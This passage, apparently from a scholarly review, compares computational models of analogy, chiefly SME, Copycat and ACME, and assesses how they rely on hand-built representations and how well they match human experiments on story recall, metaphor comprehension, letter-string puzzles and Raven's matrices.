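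They also counted the contents of PHINEAS and Copycat, to answer the complaint that programs like SME use very small representations with the relevant information already selected. The last two rows compare one demonstration problem from each program. The PHINEAS problem is an example about caloric, closely related to the hot brick example, and the Copycat problem is ijk.

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
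|---|---|---|
| Relational predicates available | 26 | 174 |
| Rules | 24 codelet types and 41 possible slippages | 64 general rules, 10 views and 9 physical processes |
| Entities in the problem | 9 | 11 |
| Relations in the problem | 15 | 88 |

The count leaves out QPE's own contents, and including them would have widened the gap. The count fully addresses the complaint about size but only partly addresses the complaint about selection, because all 88 relations could be relevant.

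Machine-made inputs keep a modeller from adjusting each example until it works, but the vocabulary still depends on human judgement. Forbus wrote QPE and helped design SME, so he shaped both the language of the descriptions and the program that compared them. PHINEAS also starts from a qualitative account of the temperatures, which is already much more abstract than what a person sees when watching a brick cool. Mitchell makes a similar point about a later system that used SME to solve visual puzzles. A sketch program generated its predicates, but people had first divided the images into objects.

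### The bridge example

Mitchell's 2021 review makes three objections to SME: it separates building a description from mapping it, its search may not scale, and it relies on the form of statements, whereas people rely on their meaning.

The objection about separation repeats the 1992 argument. The objection about search is that SME compares all plausible pairs, which Mitchell thinks might not work on descriptions much larger than usual. The greedy merge (described in Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) had already replaced the slow part of that search. But nobody has shown that it would be fast enough to handle everything a person knows about a situation.

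The objection about form rests on the "bridge" example, which compares the Golden Gate Bridge with Biden's remark about a future generation of leaders. Each pair of encodings of this example fails at a different point in SME's procedure. The last pair adds the present leaders, whom Biden's phrase does not mention.

| Golden Gate Bridge | Biden | Why the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE(golden-gate) | BRIDGE(biden, future-generation) | One is an attribute and the other a relation |
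| GOLDEN(bridge) | BRIDGE(biden, future-generation) | The bridge is now an entity, and SME pairs entities only through matching statements |
| BRIDGE(golden-gate, san-francisco, marin-county) | BRIDGE(biden, future-generation) | Marin County has no partner |
| BRIDGE(golden-gate, san-francisco, marin-county) | BRIDGE(biden, present-leaders, FUTURE-GENERATION(leaders)) | Marin County is an entity, and its partner is a statement |

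SME would succeed if both descriptions used three entities in the same order. A modeller can easily write the descriptions that way, but only after noticing what the two bridges have in common.

Re-representation can repair some of these failures. Forbus and colleagues give the example of LOUDER(Fred, Gina) and BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), which don't match because the relations have different names. If the program rewrites them as GREATER(LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)) and GREATER(SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)), they match, and loudness corresponds to size. A listener can then see that a megaphone would increase Gina's loudness just as stilts would increase Peewee's size.

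People seem to learn to do this. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner found that four-year-olds at first did no better than chance at matching black–grey–black with big–little–big. They improved after intensive practice with one dimension at a time, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as "symmetry".

The same method can also work for the third pair in the table. Suppose a program splits the Golden Gate statement into JOINS(golden-gate, san-francisco) and JOINS(golden-gate, marin-county), and rewrites the Biden statement as JOINS(biden, future-generation). SME can then pair the bridge with Biden, and Marin County with the future generation. The statement about San Francisco has no match, so SME would carry it over as an inference that Biden also joins "something like San Francisco". A listener would recognise this as the present generation of leaders.

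JOINS has no direction, so San Francisco could just as well have paired with the future generation, but the remark depends on which generation comes first. The program also needs the information that bridging consists of joining. *A Theory of Rerepresentation in Analogical Matching* (Yan, Forbus and Gentner, 2003) describes how a program can detect places where a new description might help and control re-representation. Such a program draws its suggestions from libraries of general methods. Re-representation can therefore convert a description into a form that the libraries cover, but it can't supply a fact or distinction that neither the description nor the libraries contain.

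Morrison and Dietrich thought the two sides were arguing about different things. SME explains how people understand an analogy that someone has given them, while Chalmers and colleagues wanted to know how people come up with a new one. Hand-written descriptions may be legitimate in a model of understanding. Morrison and Dietrich called structure-mapping a horizontal view, of what analogies in all subjects share, and high-level perception a vertical view, of how one analogy develops from raw input up to concepts.

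The distinction between understanding an analogy and discovering one helps with one complaint. Chalmers and colleagues had written that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. Forbus and colleagues denied saying so, since discovery would also require retrieving the solar system from memory. But the distinction doesn't settle the main disagreement, because Biden's listeners only had to understand an analogy and still had to work out what kind of thing a bridge was.

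### Copycat's hand-built concepts

The strongest argument in the 1998 reply is that Copycat's input is hand-coded too. It consists of statements about which letter stands where, with no images of the letters, so Copycat can't detect that b is an upside-down p. Hofstadter had complained that SME has no information about heat or water beyond the form of the statements. Forbus and colleagues conceded this for some of their examples and replied that Copycat has just as little information about letters.

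Copycat builds its own bonds and groups, but its designers decided in advance which concepts could slip into which, and set the numbers for how easily they slipped and how deep each concept was. Forbus and colleagues argue that nothing constrains these numbers except the wish for appealing answers. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions a similar potential criticism of the codelets, which the designer also writes in advance.

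Forbus and colleagues compare SME and Copycat on a problem that neither program had run: if abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could choose Mars if it were given the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the sun, because it can match two different functions inside the same relation. Copycat would need a built-in link between alphabetical order and distance from the sun, so its designers would have had to foresee the comparison.

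The example shows a real difference in scope, since one of the main uses of analogy is comparing two subjects that nobody has compared before. But SME's success again depends on the encoding, because the modeller has to write both orderings with GREATER and a function. If the letters were ordered by SUCCESSOR and the planets by NEXT-OUTWARD, SME would find nothing to match until something re-represented them.

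Both programs therefore depend on human preparation, but at different stages. SME's designers leave the vocabulary open, so a modeller makes new choices for each hand-written example. Copycat's designers chose its vocabulary once, for letter strings only.

### ACME on Copycat's problems

Burns and Holyoak tested the two approaches on the same problems in 1994. In her 1993 book, Mitchell had criticised ACME for considering every mapping the notation permits, for using rigid descriptions tailored to each problem, and for containing no knowledge of what its symbols mean. To answer her, Burns and Holyoak gave ACME a description of letter-string problems based entirely on concepts in Copycat's Slipnet: the letters, successor, predecessor, leftmost, rightmost, first and last.

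They divided each description into fields, such as one for alphabetical order and one for the positions in the first string, and let ACME pair items only between fields of the same kind. The base description also included the change already worked out, stating that a and b stay the same and that c changes into d. The matching field for the target was empty, and ACME had to fill it by copying the base's statements and substituting counterparts.

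For the target kji, the result was the 421-unit network mentioned earlier. Burns and Holyoak kept ACME's numerical settings constant but changed either the description or the correspondences presumed to be correct.

| Target | What the researchers changed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| kji | nothing | kjh |
| kji | presumed that start matches end and end matches start | lji |
| kji | deleted the statements identifying k and j in the target's second string | kjj |
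| kji | presumed that successor, predecessor, start and end each match themselves | kjl |
| xyz | nothing | zyw |
| xyz | presumed that start matches end and end matches start | wyz |
| xyz | replaced alphabetical order with bare definitions of the letters | xyd |

For kji, the three most common answers from both Copycat and college students are kjh, kjj and lji. Some people answer kjl, replacing the last letter, i, with the successor of the first letter, k. Copycat can't produce this answer because it would have to let "last" slip to "first" and then back again, and it allows such a slippage only once. The same restriction rules out zyw. ACME can produce both kjl and zyw because it treats consistency as a preference.

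These results weaken the claim that only a program with perception built into its mapping can handle Copycat's problems. Given Copycat's network of related concepts, ACME, a general matcher, reached the common answers and two that Copycat can't reach. Because both programs had the same network, the results also answer the criticism about meaning, at least in comparison with Copycat. The fields show how knowledge of a subject can reduce the number of pairs, though the researchers had to design the fields.

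The runs that needed changes support Mitchell more, because Burns and Holyoak chose how to see the problem and ACME only worked out what followed. Burns and Holyoak point out that presuming a match between start and end doesn't give ACME the answer, since the network still has to settle on a complete mapping. But the answer lji depends on seeing kji from its other end, which Copycat's codelets have to find by themselves. For kjj, Burns and Holyoak deleted the facts that a solver would have to overlook. They suggested that ACME could vary the strength of the critical correspondences at random, but they didn't implement this.

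They also left out problems such as mrrjjj, because ACME could not form groups. In their view, Copycat can form them only because its programmers wrote routines for the purpose, and it has gaps too. A fairly common human answer to mrrjjj is mrsjjk, in which every third letter advances by one in the alphabet. Copycat can't find this answer because it has no routine for linking every third letter.

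Burns and Holyoak did not try to reproduce how often people give each answer, and the two camps disagreed about whether these frequencies matter. Hofstadter wanted to model exceptional minds, and wrote that a few friends could judge in casual conversation whether a program's answers, and the way it reached them, seemed human. Forbus and colleagues replied that this makes it hard to discover one's mistakes, and that people can't observe all of their own mental processes. They preferred to test a model's predictions in experiments on people with no stake in the result.

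## How closely the programs matched human judgement

Gentner's group tested SME on short stories that they had already given to people. In one story, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at an old hawk named Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers and offers him some of hers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

Two other stories resemble this one in different ways. In the analogy, a small country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack by its neighbour Gagrach, offers to sell Gagrach some of its computers, and receives a promise of peace. In the surface match, Zerdia is an eagle who gives a sportsman some tail feathers so that he will promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her anyway, with a bolt that carries her own feathers. The eagle story has the same kinds of characters and events as Karla's, but the events cause one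 another in a different way.

### What people recalled and what they rated as sound

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes the experiments on people. In the first, 30 students read 32 stories. About a week later they read 18 new ones, each a counterpart of an earlier story, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They then rated each pair from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well a reader could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

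The rating instructions warned students against superficial resemblances, and this warning could have pushed them towards the analogies. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the warning and had a separate group do the ratings. They also added counterparts that matched the original in every respect.

| Shared with the original story | Soundness, first experiment | Stories recalled | Soundness, second experiment | Stories recalled |
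|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and causes (literal similarity) | not used | not used | 4.41 | 56% |
| Events and causes (analogy) | 4.40 | 44% | 4.16 | 12% |
| Characters and events (surface match) | 2.80 | 78% | 2.70 | 53% |
| Events only | 2.74 | 25% | 2.58 | 9% |

People rated analogies as much sounder than surface matches, but surface matches reminded them of the earlier stories far more often. Across the 80 pairs in the second experiment, soundness and recall were almost uncorrelated (0.008). In a third experiment, even stories that shared only characters with the originals, and not events or causes, reminded people of 17% of them, compared with 7% for analogies. In a recognition test, the students could tell the matches apart by their relations, so the low recall for analogies was not simply a failure to take in the causes.

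### SME on the same stories

Skorstad, Falkenhainer and Gentner (1987), in *Analogical Processing*, encoded five of the story sets as predicates and ran SME on them twice, once with its analogy rules and once with its mere-appearance rules, which matched only attributes and first-order relations. For the Karla set, the scores were:

| | Zerdia the country (analogy) | Zerdia the eagle (surface match) |
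|---|---|---|
| Analogy rules | 22.4 | 16.8 |
| Mere-appearance rules | 6.4 | 7.7 |

Karla's story contains five CAUSE statements. The country story matches all five and the eagle story only two. Each matching CAUSE passes evidence down to everything beneath it, so the country story scores higher under the analogy rules. The mere-appearance rules leave out the causes. Under those rules, the eagle story has ten matching statements, including one about a bird and one about a person, and the country story has eight.

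Under the mere-appearance rules, the surface match scored higher in all five sets, in line with what people recalled. Under the analogy rules, the analogy scored higher in four. In the fifth, story 21, the surface match scored higher, and Skorstad and colleagues at first thought this was an error in the program. When they checked the ratings, they found that people hadn't significantly preferred the analogy in that set either. The researchers had written the story badly, so that several things in one version corresponded to a single thing in the other. The program's agreement with people on this set is the study's most persuasive result, because nobody had expected it.

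The rest of the evidence is weaker than the decimal scores make it appear. A score of 20 can be high for one pair of stories and low for another, so the only meaningful result from each set is which of the two scores is higher, which gives ten yes-or-no comparisons in total. The researchers had also written the analogies to share causes and the surface matches to share characters, so any program that gave enough weight to shared causes would probably have rated the analogies higher.

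The match with human recall is even weaker evidence for SME. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledged that this part was "not a true simulation". People had to find the right story among 32 in memory, whereas SME received the two stories side by side and only measured their surface similarity. Gentner's theory made no prediction about recall, and the researchers chose the mere-appearance rules to fit the hypothesis that memory depends on surface similarity. LISA's retrieval scores for the surgeon and the general were also higher for the surface match, but LISA produced them through a quite different process.

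### How much depended on the encoding

To avoid tailoring the descriptions to the human results, Skorstad and colleagues fixed their conventions for writing them in advance, sometimes compared the work of several encoders, and told the encoders nothing about those results. But an encoder who doesn't know the results can still work out part of the analogy while writing the descriptions.

SME's output for the Karla set includes two matches that depended on the encoder's choices. The first pairs the hunter's taking of the feathers with Gagrach's buying of the computers. Relations could match only if they had the same name, so the encoder must have used one predicate for both (OBTAIN, in the published description of Karla's story). The second pairs the causes of the two failed attacks, arrows without feathers and missiles without Zerdian computers. The country story describes the missiles only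 as badly aimed. A human reader would probably infer that the lack of computers was the cause, but the encoder supplied that link to SME.

Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *Structural Evaluation of Analogies*, measured how much the soundness result depended on the balance between higher-order relations and appearances in each description. They prepared three versions of each of three story sets. In one version, causes and other higher-order relations predominated. In another, appearances predominated, and the surface comparison produced twice as many match hypotheses as the analogy. In the third, both comparisons produced the same number.

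The researchers had reduced the eight adjustable numbers in SME's original scoring rules to three: the starting score for two matching predicates, the starting score for two matching functions, and the multiplier applied to a score as it passes down to the arguments. They tried seven values for each, making 343 combinations. A combination fitted the human data only if the analogy outscored the surface match in all three sets.

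| How SME scored the matches | Mostly causes | Balanced | Mostly appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding the evidence, up to a maximum of 1 | 75.8% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Giving higher-order matches more points, with nothing passed down | 69.1% | 47.2% | 0% |

With the original formula, only 14 of the 343 combinations reproduced people's preferences, and only when causes dominated the descriptions. Forbus and Gentner suspected that human memories usually hold more about how things look than about causes, because people can see far more than they can explain. They called this the Specificity Conjecture and admitted that there was little direct evidence for it.

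Forbus and Gentner solved this by adding the evidence and using a large multiplier when passing it down. Some combinations then fitted all three versions, including a whole region with starting scores of 0.01 or less and a multiplier between 4 and 16. SME's current multiplier of eight is in this range. The experiment shows that SME can favour shared causes even when surface details outnumber them. But Forbus and Gentner used the human ratings to find these settings, so the ratings aren't an independent test of them.

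### Metaphors under time pressure

A different kind of test checks whether people work in the same order as SME, which aligns two descriptions before it carries any inference across. Alignment treats the two descriptions almost alike (one exception is that it joins fragments that share a statement in the base), while inference runs only from base to target. If people do work in this order, they should find "Some suburbs are parasites" and "Some parasites are suburbs" equally comprehensible when given very little time, but prefer the first when given more.

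Wolff and Gentner (2011), in *Structure-Mapping in Metaphor Comprehension*, tested this with 32 metaphors that people strongly preferred in one direction. Each sentence appeared for a fixed time, and participants then had 400 milliseconds to press a key for "comprehensible" or "incomprehensible". The test included literal statements ("Some birds are robins") and scrambled metaphors ("Some rumors are jails") to check that participants were processing the meaning at all. The table gives the percentage of sentences they called comprehensible.

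| Time on screen | Forward metaphors | Reversed metaphors | Literal statements | Scrambled metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 ms (first experiment) | 52 | 37 | 95 | 5 |
| 1,800 ms (first experiment) | 63 | 32 | 98 | 7 |
| 600 ms (second experiment) | 39 | 36 | 88 | 17 |
| 1,600 ms (second experiment) | 52 | 35 | 99 | 6 |

The first experiment, with 32 students, supported only half of the prediction. The advantage of forward metaphors grew with time but was already present at 1,200 milliseconds. Wolff and Gentner therefore moved the early deadline to 600 milliseconds and tested 48 more students. The difference between forward and reversed metaphors disappeared at that deadline, although students still found both more comprehensible than scrambled ones. Gentner and Forbus (2025) report the same pattern from a third experiment, with no difference at 500 milliseconds and a strong preference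 for forward metaphors at 1,600.

People had longer than these times suggest, because they could still answer during the 400 milliseconds after the sentence disappeared. Even so, at the 600-millisecond deadline they responded too late to about four in ten of the metaphors, and the analysis excluded those trials.

The practice session could also have strengthened the preference for forward metaphors at the longer deadlines, because the computer then marked participants wrong if they called a reversed metaphor comprehensible or a forward one incomprehensible. Since this training encouraged the preference, it can't explain why the preference was missing at the short deadlines.

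Still, finding no early difference between forward and reversed metaphors is weaker evidence than finding one would be. Wolff and Gentner point to other results that fit their account. Early comprehensibility predicted late comprehensibility for forward metaphors, with a correlation of 0.71, as it should if inference builds on an earlier alignment. The correlation for reversed metaphors was 0.26 and not significant.

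The study tested rival theories as well as SME. In Sam Glucksberg's account, someone who hears "My surgeon is a butcher" derives a category from "butcher", such as people who cut flesh crudely, and applies it to the surgeon. This processing has a direction from the start, so the forward version should have an advantage from the start too. Gentner and Forbus also contrast SME with LISA and DORA, which first select a structure in one description and then project it onto the other. The results don't separate SME from ACME as clearly, because ACME's network also treats both descriptions equally while it settles on a mapping.

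### Saying that two things differ, and saying how

SME's stages also lead to a less obvious prediction, which Sagi, Gentner and Lovett (2012) tested in *What Difference Reveals About Similarity* by showing people pairs of images. People were faster to say that two images were different when the images had little in common, but faster to name a difference when the images were very similar.

This is because the two tasks require different amounts of the comparison process. If SME's first stage finds hardly any local matches, that is enough to conclude that two things differ. Naming a difference usually requires a complete alignment, because the clearest differences are between parts with corresponding roles. Gentner and Forbus call these alignable differences. In the water and heat example, pressure and temperature are an alignable difference because each drives a flow. Similar images are easier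 to align, so their differences are available sooner.

Sagi and colleagues also reproduced the pattern with SME. The result is hard to explain with a theory that only counts shared and unshared features, because images with more unshared features offer more differences to name. Other programs that align structure might predict the same reversal if they could also detect a poor match before completing the alignment.

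### Copycat's answers and students' answers

Copycat can give different answers to the same problem, so researchers can compare how often it gives each answer with how often people do. Burns and Schreiner (1992), in *Analogy and Representation*, used the frequencies Mitchell had reported from a thousand runs on each problem. Copycat models one individual, but nobody can solve the same puzzle a thousand times without being influenced by earlier attempts, so Burns and Schreiner tested many people once each.

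A group of 140 psychology students worked on two problems in which abc changes to abd, one with the target kji and the other with mrrjjj. Of the 66 students who began with kji, 24 answered kjh and 14 answered kjj. These two answers and lji are the ones that both the students and Copycat favour. Of the 74 who began with mrrjjj, 34 answered mrrkkk and 11 answered mrrjjk, which are Copycat's two main answers to that problem.

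For both problems, a statistical test found no significant difference between the students' frequencies and the program's. However, Burns and Schreiner had removed every answer that Copycat can't produce, such as mrrkkkk, which replaces j with k and also lengthens the group by one letter. Copycat can't interpret a group in both ways at once. The comparison therefore shows that Copycat's answer frequencies resemble people's when only answers it can produce are counted, but not that it covers the range of human answers. With so few students, the test could also have missed a moderate difference. Mitchell's comparison, with 10 people for kji and 32 for mrrjjj, had found clearly different frequencies.

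The order of the problems changed the students' answers considerably. When kji came first, 36% answered kjh and 21% answered kjj. When it came second, the figures were 12% and 58%. Copycat shows no such effect because it carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Its answer frequencies therefore match those of people solving their first letter-string problem, but no longer match once people have seen even one earlier problem.

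Burns and Schreiner argued that the order effect nevertheless supports Copycat's general approach. Copycat builds a lot of structure for kji and little for mrrjjj. If people do the same, they should find it harder to carry their view of kji over to mrrjjj than the reverse. Of the 45 students who had answered mrrkkk or mrrjjk, 33 went on to answer kjj, which also advances the last item. Only 5 of the 14 who began with kjj then advanced the last item of mrrjjj.

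In a second experiment, aabbcc changed to aabbcd, which made mrrjjj the easier string to structure. The direction of transfer reversed, as Burns and Schreiner had predicted. Of the 17 students who began with the answer kjj, 14 went on to give mrrjjk, while only 10 of the 23 who began with mrrjjk went on to give kjj. But no one had run Copycat on these versions, so the prediction came from its designers' ideas about representation. Burns and Schreiner accepted that SME or ACME might produce the same effects if set up appropriately.

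On the xyz problem, where the last letter has no successor, Copycat and people differ even in their most common answer. Burns and Holyoak report that Copycat most often produces xyd, followed by wyz. When Burns gave the problem to large groups of people in a 1994 study and ruled out xya, their most common answer was wyz. This is a significant failure for a model of slippage, because wyz requires several slippages and xyd requires none.

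The agreement on kji doesn't favour Copycat over ACME either, because ACME reached the same three answers with some adjustments to its setup. But ACME gives the same answer every time it runs on the same setup, so it doesn't predict how often people will choose each one. Copycat does, so it can be tested on those frequencies as well.

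## What systems built on structure-mapping could do

SME compares two descriptions that a person or another program has already selected and written. A working system also has to find a base in memory, keep what it learns from comparisons, and turn drawings or text into predicates. Forbus's group built programs around SME for each of these jobs and then combined them into larger systems.

### MAC/FAC: retrieval by counting predicates

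Someone with a new problem may have thousands of earlier cases in memory. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) thought it implausible that a mind could run SME on all of them in the time it takes to be reminded of something. Their program, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), therefore retrieves cases in two stages.

The first stage, MAC, ignores structure and represents each description by a content vector, which lists how often each predicate occurs. It compares two descriptions by multiplying their counts for each predicate and adding the results, which gives the dot product of the vectors. The table shows this calculation for the solar system and the atom, using counts from Forbus and colleagues.

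| Predicate | Solar system | Atom | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTRACTS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAUSE | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GREATER | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| MASS | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| REVOLVE-AROUND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (objects) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| TEMPERATURE | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRAVITY | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CHARGE | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| OPPOSITE-SIGN | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 14 |

A long description would score well just by containing more statements, so MAC first scales every vector to a length of 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √24 ≈ 4.90 for the solar system and √17 ≈ 4.12 for the atom. The final score is 14 / (4.90 × 4.12) ≈ 0.69.

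Suppose that memory also contains the description of water flowing from the beaker to the vial. It has one CAUSE, two GREATER statements and four objects, so its dot product with the atom is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11, and its scaled score is 0.47. MAC keeps the best candidate and any others that score within 10% of it. The cut-off here is about 0.62, so MAC keeps only the solar system. The second stage, FAC, runs SME on the candidates MAC keeps and applies the same 10% rule to SME's scores.

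MAC can't distinguish CHASE(Fido, Fluffy) from CHASE(Fluffy, Fido), because their counts are identical. Matching PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE also adds nothing to the score. But MAC is fast, and it resembles human memory in that stories about similar characters score well even if their causes differ, because attributes carry as much weight as relations.

Forbus and colleagues tested the program on nine sets of stories from the experiments with Karla the hawk. Its memory held 18 stories, and each new story was a counterpart of one of them.

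| Shared with the stored story | Recalled by people | Retrieved by MAC/FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and causes | 56% | 100% |
| Characters and events | 53% | 89% |
| Events and causes (analogy) | 12% | 67% |

The order is the same, which is all that Forbus and colleagues required. The program found far more of the analogies than people did, but its task was easier, because people had to recall the 32 stories after a week, from among everything else they knew. The program kept the same order in a harder test with 36 stories in memory. On average, MAC passed 3.4 stories at a time to FAC, which kept 1.6 of them.

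ARCS, a rival program by a group that included ACME's designers, uses a network similar to ACME's to compare the new story with memory. When it had to find Karla's story among 100 fables, it responded more weakly to the surface match than to a story that shared only events, the reverse of what people do. This result favours the simpler program, although it comes from a single set of stories.

The researchers wrote the descriptions for MAC/FAC by hand. Karla's story includes 26 statements that each give one attribute, such as ANTLERED(deer) and SOFT(feathers). Because MAC counts predicates, the researchers' choice of how many such statements to write affects how much surface resemblance matters.

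### SAGE: generalisations with frequencies

SAGE (the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine) uses comparisons to learn a category from examples. Forbus and colleagues describe how it would learn about birds:

1. It stores the first example, a sparrow.
2. When a thrush arrives, SME compares the two. If the score is above a preset threshold, SAGE stores their common structure as a generalisation.
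3. A starling and a finch are similar enough to join it, and the result is roughly the concept of a songbird.
4. A stork is too different, so SAGE stores it separately. If a heron and an egret arrive later, they can form a second generalisation with the stork, of tall, long-legged birds.

SAGE also records how often each fact holds among the examples it has merged. *Analogy as the Swiss Army Knife of Human-like Learning* (Forbus, 2024) shows part of a generalisation learned from sketches of aeroplanes. One part of the aeroplane has a tiny area in all the sketches (1.0) and is elliptical in most of them (0.75). It is above a second part in every sketch (1.0) and above a third part in half of them (0.5). These numbers could come from as few as four sketches. In that case, adding a fifth in which the first part was not elliptical would lower the frequency of that fact from 3/4 to 3/5.

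These frequencies let SAGE keep a fact that is usually true without treating it as a definition. SAGE depends on both SME and MAC/FAC, which retrieves the stored examples and generalisations that a new example might join. People still supply the category labels and the threshold.

A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that a generalisation will be useful. In *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction*, Blass and Forbus added a test for cases that come with solutions. Before merging two of them, their program checks whether the mapping between the cases would have solved them.

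### PHINEAS and the missing pipe

PHINEAS, the program that explained a cooling brick by analogy with flowing water, built a whole theory of heat flow rather than only filling in one missing CAUSE statement. *Scientific Theory Formation Through Analogical Inference* (Falkenhainer, 1987) describes an early version that used the example of a hot horseshoe in cold water.

PHINEAS ran SME twice. The first run compared how the two situations changed over time. The pressures in a beaker and a vial had become equal, and so had the temperatures of the horseshoe and the water. SME therefore paired the beaker with the horseshoe, the vial with the water, pressure with temperature, and the amount of water with heat. The second run kept these pairs and carried over the theory of liquid flow. The new theory stated that if a path is open and the horseshoe is hotter than the water, then

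rate of flow = temperature(horseshoe) − temperature(water)

and the flow reduces the heat of the horseshoe and increases the heat of the water.

The theory of liquid flow also requires a pipe, and nothing in the description of the horseshoe corresponded to one. SME therefore used one of its placeholders, "skolem pipe". (Logicians use Thoralf Skolem's name for a symbol that represents an unknown thing.) Falkenhainer compared this to the ether, the substance physicists once believed must exist to carry light.

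The later version of PHINEAS, described in Falkenhainer's *A Unified Approach to Explanation and Theory Formation* (1990), tried to replace such placeholders with real objects. It used the surface between the brick and the water as the path, but no known substance fitted as the one that flows, so it created one and assumed it was a liquid, like water. Its background knowledge ruled out a liquid inside a solid brick, so it replaced LIQUID with a new predicate, PHASE-1. The resulting theory is close to the eighteenth-century theory of caloric, and it reproduced the observed temperatures in simulation.

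PHINEAS preferred explanations that required no new kinds of entity. In another test, an unknown object connected a beaker and a vial, and the water level fell in one and rose in the other. The program considered four explanations: liquid flow, a leaky container, dissolving and boiling. Only liquid flow made consistent predictions, and it needed just one assumption, that the unknown object was a path for fluid.

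Falkenhainer tested PHINEAS on more than a dozen examples. It explained osmosis by analogy with liquid flow, evaporation by analogy with boiling, and the twisting of a suspended disk by analogy with a weight on a spring. PHINEAS could not combine several analogies in one explanation, and Falkenhainer had not finished the part meant to repair a failed theory. The program also produced a conjecture whenever it found a consistent one, however weak, so it could not determine that its knowledge was insufficient.

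People gave PHINEAS its theories of physical processes and the library of cases they explained. They also gave it a large hint about which case to use. The description of the brick came with a label meaning that two quantities approach each other and become equal, and only one case in memory had the same label. Falkenhainer acknowledged that this method did not explain how a program would form such labels or recognise when they apply. PHINEAS is therefore better evidence that a program can build and test a theory from an analogy than that it can find the analogy.

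### CogSketch: drawings into predicates

CogSketch let researchers give SME the same puzzles that people solve. CogSketch takes vector drawings, made of lines and shapes with known coordinates, rather than grids of pixels. For the studies of visual puzzles, researchers redrew the problems in PowerPoint and pasted them into CogSketch, which then computed relative sizes and relations such as above, left of, inside and partially overlapping.

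It can describe a picture at the level of groups of similar objects, single objects or an object's edges, so a square can be one item or four. *Spatial Routines for Sketches* (2019) presents a single framework behind three models that use these descriptions, one each for geometric analogies, an odd-one-out test and Raven's Progressive Matrices.

For Evans's geometric analogies, the program compares figure A with B, and C with each possible answer. It then describes the results of these comparisons and uses SME to compare the descriptions. It chooses the answer whose difference from C is most like the difference between A and B. Evans's ANALOGY needed separate methods for comparing figures and for comparing changes, but this program uses SME for both.

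Forbus and colleagues say that the model Andrew Lovett and others built in 2009 was the first program since ANALOGY to both encode Evans's figures automatically and solve the same range of problems. When its first interpretation failed, the model tried another, for example treating a change as a rotation instead of a reflection. People took longer on the problems where it did this. In an extended version, the model's changes of strategy and the number of elements it had to keep track of accounted for 95% of the variation in people's solution times.

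The odd-one-out test, or visual oddity task, has 45 problems, each asking the solver to pick which of six images doesn't belong. The model finds what half of the images have in common, then looks for an image that fits this description much worse than the others. If it finds none, it changes the level of description. It solved 39 problems, and the six it missed were among the hardest for people.

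Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues had given this test to North Americans and to the Mundurukú, an indigenous people of South America. Lovett and Forbus removed parts of the model to see which problems it would fail. The results suggested that the Mundurukú paid more attention to edges, and North Americans to whole objects and groups. Testing this hypothesis would require new experiments with people.

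### Raven's Progressive Matrices

A typical problem in Raven's test shows a grid of three rows and three columns with the last image missing, and the solver chooses the missing image from eight answers. Psychologists value the test because people's scores predict how well they do on many other tests of reasoning. Lovett and Forbus (2017), in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, tested their model on all 60 problems of the standard version. The model usually works as follows:

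1. It compares neighbouring images in each of the top two rows and records how the objects change.
2. It compares the two rows. If their patterns of change differ too much, it describes the rows in another way and tries again.
3. It applies the common pattern to the bottom row to work out the missing image.
4. It chooses the answer most similar to that image. If the third step fails, it tries each answer in the empty space and keeps the one that makes the bottom row most like the others.

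Re-representation is important in the first step. In one problem that Lovett and Forbus designed to resemble the real ones, the three shapes in a row seem to have nothing in common. The model breaks them into edges, finds the edges that all three share, and joins these into a single object that stays the same across the row. The first image then has two extra vertical edges, the second has two extra horizontal edges, and the third has neither. The model carries out perception, mapping and re-representation as separate steps in sequence, which Lovett and Forbus see as evidence against the claim that a program has to mix perception with mapping.

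The model solved 56 of the 60 problems, which put it in the 75th percentile for American adults by 1993 norms. Gentner and Forbus later gave its result as the 61st percentile, but in the 2017 article that is the percentile for a group of university students. The students took only the 36 problems with three rows and columns. They averaged 30, which Lovett and Forbus converted to 54 out of 60 by assuming perfect scores on the easier problems. The model solved 32 of the same 36 problems. Average scores on this test tend to rise over time, so 56 would probably earn a lower percentile today.

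The four problems the model missed were among the six hardest for people. Two depend on features such as the number of edges in a shape or the number of shapes in a group. In the third, the model didn't detect that it needed to break up the shapes. The fourth requires subtracting the number of loops inside a shape from the number outside. The researchers knew the model had no method for this, so they counted the problem as wrong without running the model on it.

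Lovett and Forbus also used the model to explain why some problems are harder than others. Four features of its solutions, including the number of elements in the pattern of change and whether it had to reorganise the shapes, accounted for 67% of the variation in difficulty across 31 problems. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they replaced some of the features after seeing how well earlier sets fitted the same problems. The model didn't predict which wrong answers people choose.

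The puzzles still needed some preparation by hand. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010), which describes an earlier version, states that the model computes all its representations automatically. The 2017 article adds that a user has to divide each image into separate objects before CogSketch begins. The researchers also replaced the dashed lines in one problem with grey ones, because CogSketch could not recognise dashes. The best-known earlier models of the test still received much more help, since they started from hand-written symbolic descriptions of the images.

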